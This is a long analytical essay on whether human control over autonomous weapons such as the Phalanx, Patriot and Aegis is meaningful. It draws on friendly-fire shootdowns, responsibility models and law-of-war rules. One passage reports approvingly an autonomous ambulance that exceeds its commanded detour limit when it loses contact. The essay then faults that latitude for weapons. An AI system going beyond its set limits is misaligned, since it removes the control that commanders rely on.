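In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain gave the order to fire. The Airbus was climbing inside a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was an F-14 descending to attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, they misinterpreted the Aegis computer's data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing.

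The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. A sailor had picked up a military transponder code and announced an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft, since the sailor had aimed the query at the airfield and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. When the plane was less than 15 miles away, another crew member reported that it was losing altitude. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later, while the plane was above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

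Crowe doubted that the altitude report settled the matter. The ship was already in a gunfight, and the plane was approaching at five or six miles a minute without answering warnings. But Crowe was not a neutral judge. He had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, and the investigation contradicted both claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

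A computer acting on its own altitude data would not have concluded that the plane was diving, which is a fair argument for more automation, but it might still have fired. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, and a simple rule based on heading, speed and failure to respond might also have classified the airliner as a target. The system's large display contributed to the human error because it did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended changing that.

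Crews with poor information about the air traffic around them shot down two later airliners. In July 2014 a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. A Buk launcher can fire using only its own radar, without the separate search radar and command vehicle that normally help its crew tell aircraft apart. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had not realigned its system after moving, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. It also reported that the operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, rejected Iran's account as incomplete.

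A recent American case resembles the Tornado's. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, and nearly hit another. The two aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the captain decided to fire because he believed the jet was an anti-ship missile. The ship's friend-or-foe system was not working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The data link kept failing, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) traces the error to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

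People also make such mistakes with little or no automation. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), the roboticist and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings recalls the American F-15 pilots who mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones in 1994 and killed all 26 people aboard. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes ordering an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to fire on what turned out to be its own side, after radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners had all indicated that the target was hostile. Ramos still wants a human to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or structured airspace. However, the skies over Iraq in 2003 were busy and complex, and the F/A-18 case suggests that even structured airspace can be confusing on radar.

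*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December. These cases of friendly fire show that human approval does not always prevent mistakes. They don't show that a veto is useless, because that would require comparing a machine alone with a machine that a person can correct.

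### Whether minimal control has become normal

Bode and Watts argue that the accidents reflect more than bad luck and bad training. They call human control of air defences "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast, the task is too complex and the demands on them are too great. Second, the phrase "human control" came to mean less over decades of upgrades. Operators are left with a small role that is also impossibly hard.

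They argue that this practice has created an unspoken norm about what role a person should play in an attack, which now exists alongside the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats may agree that control must be meaningful while their armed forces already accept much less.

Hawley supplies the best evidence for this. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. Officials assert that a system meets this requirement even when it means little more than "a warm body" at the console. This matches what the argument against the requirement predicts, which is that the rule survives because people no longer expect it to require anything.

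But the official response in 2003 is evidence against a settled norm. If everyone had accepted the passive operator, the Defense Science Board would hardly have asked for more operator control, and the Air Force would hardly have taken away Patriot crews' authority to fire. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but call them tactical, because nobody then asked whether automating air defence further was a good idea. That seems right about the Defense Science Board, which recommended better software, displays and training. It is harder to show that the norm weakens the treaty talks, since Bode and Watts themselves describe it as unspoken. They also draw a different lesson from the one premise 3 suggests. They want the law to specify what operators need, so that a stop button alone would no longer be enough.

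### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on the operator's part. Let Y be the machine's classification of a contact, target or not, and X the person's decision to engage or abort. The human share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no choice with probability p of yes, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left about the operator's decision once the machine's classification is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, since no uncertainty is left, and 1 if the operator's decisions are independent of the machine's output.

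Suppose a system labels half of all contacts as targets, and the operator follows each kind of label 95 per cent of the time. The operator then engages half of all contacts, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the label, the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the human share is 29 per cent. If the operator instead goes against the label once in a hundred contacts, the human share is 8 per cent.

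Douer and Meyer then ask how often a rational operator should go against the machine. They borrow a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. The more sensitive the machine is relative to the person, the more the person should defer to it. If the operator weighs errors as the machine was designed to, the human share drops below 20 per cent once the machine's d′ is more than double the person's, and is close to nothing above triple. An operator who cares much more than the designers did about hitting an airliner should defer less, and the human share can then rise to 40 or 50 per cent even with a far more sensitive machine.

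In the model, a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have exactly the same share. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two is not always as large as people think. But the model leaves out time by assuming that the operator always gets to decide. When the operator only has a veto, the missile may launch before they have decided whether to stop it.

Under the formula, an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, while one who overruled it once in a thousand contacts would score about 1 per cent, even if each refusal saved an airliner. The score measures influence over the whole run of decisions, but shows little about whether that influence does any good or comes when it matters.

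Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. Each student judged whether rectangles on a screen were long ("defective") or short ("intact"), while a red or green light showed a computer's classification. Every student used two of these aids, one right 87 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent. Some students had an easy version of the task and others a hard one.

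| Student's own ability | Computer aid | Human share the model predicts | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except for low-ability students with the accurate aid, who relied on themselves far more than they should have. Their influence made the results worse. The students and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, against 2.3 for the aid alone, so the students would have done better to obey the light.

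This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which Hawley blames for the Patriot shootdowns. The settings may explain the difference. The students had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle, they were not under fire, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. A Patriot crew might go through a war without learning how often its computer was wrong.

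Experiments closer to warfare do find over-trust. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, had people decide in a simulation whether to fire on a target they had glimpsed among others moments earlier. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. In another 2024 study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were wary of it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more came closer to relying on it the right amount. Neither study used trained crews, so their figures don't apply to a Patriot battery. Together with the students' results, the two studies suggest that both over-trust and under-trust depend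 on what people know about the machine and what feedback they get.

A power to veto can therefore amount to control, but a stop button is poor evidence that its operator has control. A ship's crew may exercise real judgment when it tracks one aircraft for several minutes, with working radios and a friend-or-foe system it has reason to trust, but it does not when it faces six missiles at once. If a rule required the operator to have time, independent information, understanding and authority, fully autonomous weapons would fail it, and premise 3 would be false of that rule. But the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would also have failed it, because it lacked a radio, and commanders would have had to choose between breaking the rule and leaving their troops undefended.

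### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings would judge a weapon by how well it performs rather than by whether a human controls it. On this view, requiring human control makes people act under time pressure and with too much information, the conditions in which they perform worst. Cummings would instead require two certifications in advance. Commanders and their lawyers would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than humans do in similar circumstances. Cummings would also end the protection from liability that American arms makers have when their weapons cause accidents.

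The proposal concerns offensive weapons, but it would suit defensive ones at least as well, since their class of targets is narrower. The main difficulty, as Cummings conceded in 2019, was that engineers did not yet know how to test systems that learn from data, or how to predict when those systems would misidentify something. Cummings thought weapons relying on machine vision were then far from meeting the standard.

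Even a simple rule-based system would be hard to certify against rare errors. The Patriot force shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new system does better, testers would need about 61,500 independent trials, roughly three times 20,500, without a single mistaken shot. The trials would also have to include the conditions that matter, such as a dead transponder, missing codes and a radar picking up interference. Testers could run that many trials in simulation, but only for failures that somebody has thought of.

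Many of the causes of the 2003 shootdowns also lay outside the weapon. The Patriot might well have been certified on its record against ballistic missiles, but the certificate would not have covered the radios still in transit or the route that planners gave the Tornado.

A certificate would not satisfy people who object to machines making life-and-death decisions, however accurate the machines are. Cummings, by contrast, argues that armed forces will have an obligation to use autonomous targeting if it ever proves superior to human targeting.

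## Whether switching the weapon on counts as the human decision

The activation reading of the requirement moves all of the human's work to before the battle, whereas certification would move only part of it. On this reading, people make the human decision when they choose where, when and against what a weapon may act, and then switch it on. A British minister relied on this reading in June 2013, telling the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could operate automatically, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record.

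The British campaign group Article 36 had rejected that answer two months earlier in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that nobody imagines an autonomous weapon operating without a person having set some parameters, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". If the minister's standard is right, a Phalanx in automatic mode meets the requirement. The second half of premise 3 implies that every fully autonomous weapon would then meet it too.

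### The case for deciding in advance

Horowitz wants officials to drop terms like "human in the loop" because they suggest that someone oversees a weapon continuously, which is not true even of many ordinary weapons, such as an artillery shell in flight. Horowitz asks instead for an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it. If a future drone had orders to attack enemy bombers, the commander who authorised its mission would be accountable for what it shot down. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need more oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet a much wider variety of objects and situations. The "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to leave a weapon unsupervised. So even on this view, switching a weapon on gives a commander more control in some places than in others.

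The essay on The Cove, which says that a human "starts the loop", emphasizes the weapon's settings. These can be as simple as the trigger weight of an anti-tank mine or as complex as the combination of sound, magnetism and pressure that sets off a modern sea mine. An Aegis crew would choose different settings in the crowded Persian Gulf than far out in the Pacific. Operators would also need criteria for when to switch to automatic and back.

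The essay limits this argument to engagements too fast for people. Where operators have minutes or hours, it accepts only a human in the loop. But its examples include sea mines and Harpy drones, which can wait or search for hours or longer. Those weapons work alone mostly because operators can't reliably communicate with them, not because the decision has to be quick. A lack of communications could justify automatic operation of any length, not just the short period that a lack of time justifies.

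Wood (2026) makes the fullest case, and applies it to weapons that nobody can stop after launch. A commander can limit such a weapon before releasing it. Some limits are physical, since a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others restrict where and when the weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or release it at night when farmers are indoors. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must not strike.

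Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood places human control in the policy loop, because a weapon that does what its user intended extends the user's will. A soldier who approves whatever a computer recommends is in the firing loop but has handed the judgment to the computer. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit that description well, so Wood is right that a late human decision is not always better than an early one. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since nobody could set reliable limits for them.

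### The landmine objection

Somebody also decides to lay a landmine. A designer sets its trigger weight, an officer approves the minefield, and a soldier picks the spot. The mine then explodes under whoever steps on it, who may be a child twenty years after the war. If activating a weapon counts as a human decision on every attack that follows, landmines satisfy the requirement, and so does every other weapon, because a person always deploys it.

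This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a view must be false because it has an absurd consequence. The Cove's essay accepts the consequence and lists landmines among the weapons for which a human starts the loop. But accepting it means conceding premise 3, because a requirement that a landmine meets excludes nothing.

The better reply is that activation alone was never enough, and that the operating limits provide the human control. Wood argues that deploying a weapon does not by itself amount to control. The deployer must also know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and know how to narrow the possible outcomes.

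By this standard, an ordinary anti-personnel mine does badly. It has a tight limit on place, since it stays where the soldier put it, but no limit on time and almost none on who sets it off. The officer who approved the minefield can't know who will be walking there in ten years. An anti-tank mine does much better if it is in a fenced field, needs the weight of a heavy vehicle to set it off, and has a timer that disarms it after a month, though a loaded bus could still trigger it. Someone activated both mines, but the officer has far more control over what the second one destroys.

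### Ten minutes at sea and a month in a province

The reply needs testing on weapons that differ more. Suppose a Phalanx guards a ship for ten minutes against fast inbound objects, and a group of drones that nobody can recall spends a month searching a province for "enemy vehicles". In each case a commander has set a place, a period and a class of targets.

A simple estimate of the mistakes to expect is

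M = n × T × q

where n is the number of objects that are not lawful targets but come within the weapon's reach each day, T is the number of days the weapon is switched on, and q is the chance that it attacks any one of them by mistake. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the drones are a thousand times less likely than the gun to mistake any one object.

| | Ship's gun | Drones in the province |
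|---|---|---|
| Non-targets within reach each day (n) | 1 aircraft | 20,000 vehicles |
| Time switched on (T) | 10 minutes (0.007 days) | 30 days |
| Chance of mistaking each one (q) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mistaken attacks to expect (M) | 0.00007, or 1 in 14,400 | 6 |

The drones are far more accurate but can be expected to make six mistaken attacks, because they meet many more vehicles over a much longer time. The chance of at least one mistake passes 1 per cent after about 72 minutes. If the commander confined the drones to a hundredth of the province, with a hundredth of the traffic, the chance would take five days to reach that level. Limits on place and time therefore greatly reduce the danger, and a stricter limit on one can make up for a looser limit on the other.

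The formula is useful only if the commander knows n and q, and the ship's captain can come close to knowing both. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 150 km in ten minutes, and the ship's radar can usually detect any high-flying aircraft within that distance. But a low-flying aircraft may come over the horizon only four minutes before it could reach the ship. For the other six minutes, the captain depends on reports from other ships and aircraft, or on somebody watching the screen who can switch the gun off.

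The commander in the province knows much less. A truck driving at 50 km/h can cross 100 km in two hours, and a month contains 360 such periods. During that month, refugees may take to the roads, the harvest may bring out heavy machinery, and enemy soldiers may start travelling in civilian trucks. A crew may try to surrender, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. No sensor measures whether a vehicle is an "enemy", so the software has to infer this from shape, markings or movement. An error rate from last year's tests may not hold next week. The commander might make a fair estimate for the first hour, but any figure for the fourth week would be a guess.

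Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes the same point using the example of an archer, whose control over an arrow depends on how long it takes to land and what could blow it off course in the meantime. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss a more formal version by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. In his version, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. That confidence falls as the situation becomes more cluttered and less certain.

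Foresight therefore fails when the facts behind an order can change before the order expires. No fixed time limit applies, because a patch of ocean may stay empty for a day while traffic at a road junction may change in a minute. The Harpy can search for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy could move a radar next to a school. A Phalanx left in automatic mode for a week near a busy airport would also fail this test, even though the same gun passed for ten minutes at sea.

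Experts disagree about some intermediate cases. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this borderline but would not allow it, because the missile, not the operator, selects the target. They note that the original version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had to add laser guidance to let a person select the target. But on Wood's account, a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon to do it has willed each of those attacks. The two positions are closer than they seem if the test is what the operator knows. An operator who has just watched twenty tanks enter an empty valley has in effect selected those tanks, unlike one who marks a box on a map because tanks often pass that way.

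Premise 3 is therefore false of activation within tight limits. Switching the gun on for ten minutes counts as the human decision, but starting the month-long search does not. This reading does not draw the line where campaigners want it, because it limits how far ahead people can authorise force and does not separate supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones. A missile that nobody can call back could pass if someone fired it at a patch of sea holding only enemy warships. The gun near the airport would fail even with an operator at the stop button, unless the operator had enough time and information to use it.

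### Article 36 and control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the group Article 36, which in 2013 demanded such control over "individual attacks". It set out three conditions. The operator and planners need information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

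Whether a Phalanx in automatic mode meets the requirement depends on what counts as one attack. If each missile the gun shoots at is a separate attack, the gun fails, because nobody takes a positive action to start each one. But Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects. A sailor who sees six missiles coming and switches the gun to automatic has arguably started one attack on all six, while a sailor who switched it on the evening before has not. The group says control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

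Wood calls the demand a ban in disguise, and argues that it would outlaw anti-missile guns and the protection systems on armoured vehicles. That criticism is fair if the demand is for a human decision on every shot. But Wood also points out that in international law an "attack" can be a larger operation than a single strike, and under that meaning much of the criticism no longer applies. Article 36 did not ask navies to scrap their guns. It acknowledged the argument that operators can use them lawfully if they understand the sensor and control where and for how long it runs. The group objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits, and it feared a slippery slope. This fear was reasonable, since the doctrine described firing without human authority as "only a small technical step" from existing drone surveillance.

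Some who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" left out the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that without those words people could read it as control over weapon systems, over selecting and engaging, or over attacks. A captain who maintains a gun and chooses its mode controls the weapon system, so every navy already complies under the first meaning.

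### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define the phrase more precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if whatever produced it responds to reasons and is their own, so they may not be responsible for what they do under the influence of a powerful drug. The paper extends this to actions that people carry out through machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

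The first is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate failure with a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but in fact relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were right until it was given a picture of a husky in the snow, which it classified as a wolf.

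The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Neither this condition nor the first requires anyone to act at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control can work at a distance in space and time.

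A close-in weapon system can meet the tracking condition in one place and fail it in another. The captain's reason for firing is that an enemy missile is about to hit the ship, but the Phalanx responds to speed, heading and the ability to hit the ship. In open ocean during a missile attack, an object with those features is likely enough to be an enemy missile. Near an airfield or a friendly carrier, it could be a friendly aircraft, and the gun then has the same fault as the program looking for snow. A navy can partly fix this by changing the surroundings instead of the gun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they do not meet cyclists, and a captain can similarly order friendly aircraft to stay away.

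The gun meets the tracing condition if the captain knows how it behaves, for example that it ignores friend-or-foe replies, and expects to answer for switching it on. Its three tests are simple enough for a captain to learn. Aegis meets the condition less easily, since Montgomery found that its operators did not fully understand how their own doctrine statements interacted.

Wood objects that tracking is too strict a requirement. A thermostat cannot respond to the fact that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, yet its owner controls it. If the colleague falls ill, the owner has controlled it carelessly. Wood even says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun. By that reasoning, the landmine again counts as under meaningful control, because the soldier who buried it controlled it in the same way. Wood's other standard, reasonable foresight,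 is stronger and does not have this result.

Tracking is also less demanding than Wood suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may still have meaningful control, because the weapon does what the commander wants. They treat control as necessary for an acceptable attack, but not sufficient. A commander who laid mines without caring who stepped on them might satisfy both conditions for control, so any case against the minefield would have to rest on the laws of war.

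### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one standard that fits every weapon. They reject the Dutch government's approach, which lets commanders exercise control at the planning stage, because it leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, which would prohibit the Phalanx and Iron Dome.

Instead they give three reasons for needing a human. A person has to be able to catch failures that the engineers did not foresee. Someone has to be criminally responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. And a moral agent, which a machine is not, has to make the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works. They adapt five levels of control from Noel Sharkey.

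| Level | What the person does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Any weapon |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Any weapon |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Targets that people chose in planning; people or crewed targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Watches, and can stop the attack | Purely defensive weapons against materiel targets |
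| 5 | Sets the goals beforehand and takes no further part | Nowhere, unless the limits on space and time are so severe that the decision is still reliably a person's |

The first two levels are the default. To use a weapon at a lower level of control, a state would need other states to agree to an exception for that type of weapon and use. This is stricter than leaving each country to review its own weapons, since a government can change its own policy.

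Amoroso and Tamburrini say that the Phalanx is acceptable at level 4 when it defends against shells and missiles. They also warn that speed can leave a supervisor with only the illusion of control, and that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override. Their exception therefore depends less on the supervisor's veto than on the targets being unmanned.

But the Phalanx also engages low-flying aircraft. An attacking jet has a pilot, so firing at it on the high seas requires level 3, where a person approves the target. In automatic mode, the gun would therefore comply with the rule when firing at a missile but break it when firing at a jet, and its tests cannot distinguish the two. The crew could not fix this with the speed settings, because a jet can fly about as fast as a subsonic missile. To follow the rule, a captain would have to use automatic mode only when no crewed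 aircraft could come within range. Foresight requires much the same limit, but for a different reason.

### Command in place of control

Some writers would give up the word "control". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the problem that battle leaves too little time for careful moral reasoning. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. It would record what a weapon may do in situations that people have thought through beforehand. Engineers would use simulation to slow down fast engagements, so that people could work through each decision, and to speed up operations that are too slow to hold anyone's attention. This is a sensible way to prepare a captain to use a ship's gun. The comparison with medicine is limited, though, because patients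 consent to risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that constant oversight defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and gives an enemy a radio link to jam, and that a machine should instead receive the commander's intent and act on its own within it. This builds on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of commanders setting an operation's purpose and bounds and letting subordinates decide how to achieve it.

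Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an unarmed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to send a recommendation if any detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, the kind of initiative an officer would want from a good soldier.

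That seems right for an ambulance. A weapon with the same freedom could exceed its limits whenever it lost contact with its commander, which is when those limits are the only control left. If a commander cannot rely on the limits of place, time and target, the landmine objection applies in full again.

Mission command also works between people partly because a lieutenant shares the commander's understanding and can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines. They hope to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences, without trying to predict everything it will do. A Phalanx raises none of these problems because it applies the same few tests every time and shows no initiative. It is therefore easy to accept that a human commands the gun, but only because the captain has already fixed what it may do.

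### Who answers for a wrong attack

Suppose a captain checks that the airspace is clear, warns friendly aircraft away and switches the gun to automatic for ten minutes. A friendly jet with a dead radio then dives towards the ship, and the gun kills the pilot. The captain set every limit lawfully. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that such cases create a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

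Horowitz would say that the commander who authorised the weapon is accountable. Wood agrees that the person who deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does, and compares that person to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. Hepworth and colleagues say that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people made the decisions that led to the deployment.

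All three replies identify somebody to question, but a person can be answerable without being guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. A commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen the error. The programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each plead that they played only a small part. The state could pay compensation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini deny that this can replace punishing individuals, which serves to declare that the act was wrong.

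In the captain's case, probably nobody is guilty, but not because the gun was in automatic mode. Under the law, an artillery officer is not usually guilty if a child walks unseen into a lawful target while the shell is in the air. Human approval does not guarantee that someone will be held responsible either. According to the British Ministry of Defence, a Patriot crew launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado. US Central Command disciplined no one. If the captain had left the gun on knowing that friendly jets were about to land nearby, the captain would be to blame.

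In the search of the province, by contrast, a commander with reliable test results would know that about six attacks were likely to hit the wrong vehicles, but not which ones. The commander could not plead ignorance and would have to justify the expected deaths before giving the order. A responsibility gap arises when one person knows the error rate and another gives the order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen without bad intent. The programmers know the machine's limits but believe its use is the commanders' business. The commanders know they are responsible but think the machine is better than it is. Neither the programmers nor the commanders satisfy the tracing condition.

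A rule that the commander is always responsible would not close that gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before each deployment. The list includes the likely presence of civilians, whether staff could shut the weapon down quickly, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders could do all this without much better training.

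A rule could instead require whoever sets the weapon's limits to have its test results and sign a record of the place, period, targets and expected mistakes. Investigators could then compare what the commander knew with what happened. A ship's captain could fill in such a record for the next ten minutes, but a commander could not do so reliably for the fourth week in the province, because the engineers would have no sound basis for estimating how many vehicles the weapon would wrongly attack.

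## Whether defence, target or place can mark the line

According to premise 4, no principled and checkable difference separates a ship's gun from a fully autonomous weapon, apart from the human role. Armed forces act as if there were one. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, military radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, many stay in one place, and an operator watches almost all of them. Someone who finds the Phalanx acceptable could cite any of these facts, the gun's defensive purpose, or the simple signs by which it identifies a missile. But current practice alone doesn't defeat premise 4, because a criterion also needs a moral or legal reason behind it and has to sort the hard cases correctly.

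### Three rules of the law of war

Many of the reasons come from three rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out their wording. Distinction requires armed forces to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only those targets. It also protects enemies who clearly show that they want to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack include doing "everything feasible" to verify the target, and choosing weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm.

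An incoming anti-ship missile poses few problems under these rules. It has nobody on board, has no civilian use and cannot surrender, so distinction only requires the gun to identify it. Over open sea, few civilians are within range of stray rounds and falling debris, and the military advantage is the survival of the ship's crew. Proportionality matters more on land, which is why the trailer-mounted Phalanx fires shells that self-destruct in flight. A crew with seconds to act can feasibly take few precautions beyond relying on speed and heading, which are good evidence of a missile at sea.

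Lawyers disagree about when someone has to verify the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty concerns the particular object under attack, so switching a weapon on is not enough to fulfil it. The operator can settle in advance that anti-ship missiles are lawful targets, but whether this object is one still has to be established. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make. For a missile, the two views lead to much the same result, because every anti-ship missile is a lawful target and the gun's tests only have to identify one. The results differ for a truck, which may be a lawful target in the morning and a civilian vehicle by the afternoon.

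Unlike a missile, a crewed aircraft might be an airliner, or its pilot might be trying to surrender, which pilots can signal by rocking their wings. The Phalanx has no test for that. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* plays down the problem, arguing that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry friend-or-foe transponders. But an airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, as fast as many fighters fly on patrol, and the Phalanx ignores transponder replies.

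The three rules also do not cover an army's own forces. The Patriot crews who killed three friendly airmen in 2003 probably did not break any of these rules. People who want a human to decide on each attack want this partly to prevent such mistakes, so a criterion that ensures compliance with the law may still not satisfy them.

### Defensive purpose

The crew of a ship under missile attack did not choose the time or place of the fight. The attacker made it necessary to fire, and the crew will die if nobody shoots the missile down. Automatic defence may also prevent wars. Velez-Green (2015) argues in *The South Korean Sentry* that robot guns on South Korea's border make an invasion less likely to succeed and therefore less tempting.

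These are moral and strategic reasons. The law of war does not support the distinction, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The rules protecting civilians therefore apply to a sentry gun whichever side of the border it guards.

A rule that allows weapons with a defensive purpose would also allow some that many people want to ban. South Korea's sentry guns are as defensive as the Phalanx, but they aim at people. A mine can protect a country's own harbour or blockade an enemy's. Even the Harpy could sometimes qualify, since a country under bombardment could use it against the radars that guide the enemy's missiles and call this defence. Velez-Green admits that states could misuse the label, and suggests that defensive robots should be stationary and short-ranged so that they are useless for conquest. This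 would in effect judge weapons by place instead of purpose.

A narrower rule marks the line better. It would let a weapon fire by itself only at something already on its way to hit what the weapon protects. The Phalanx's tests for speed and heading come close to applying this rule. The Harpy fails it because it attacks radars, which are not on their way to hit anything. Mines that sink passing ships also fail it, as do sentry guns that fire at anyone who crosses a line.

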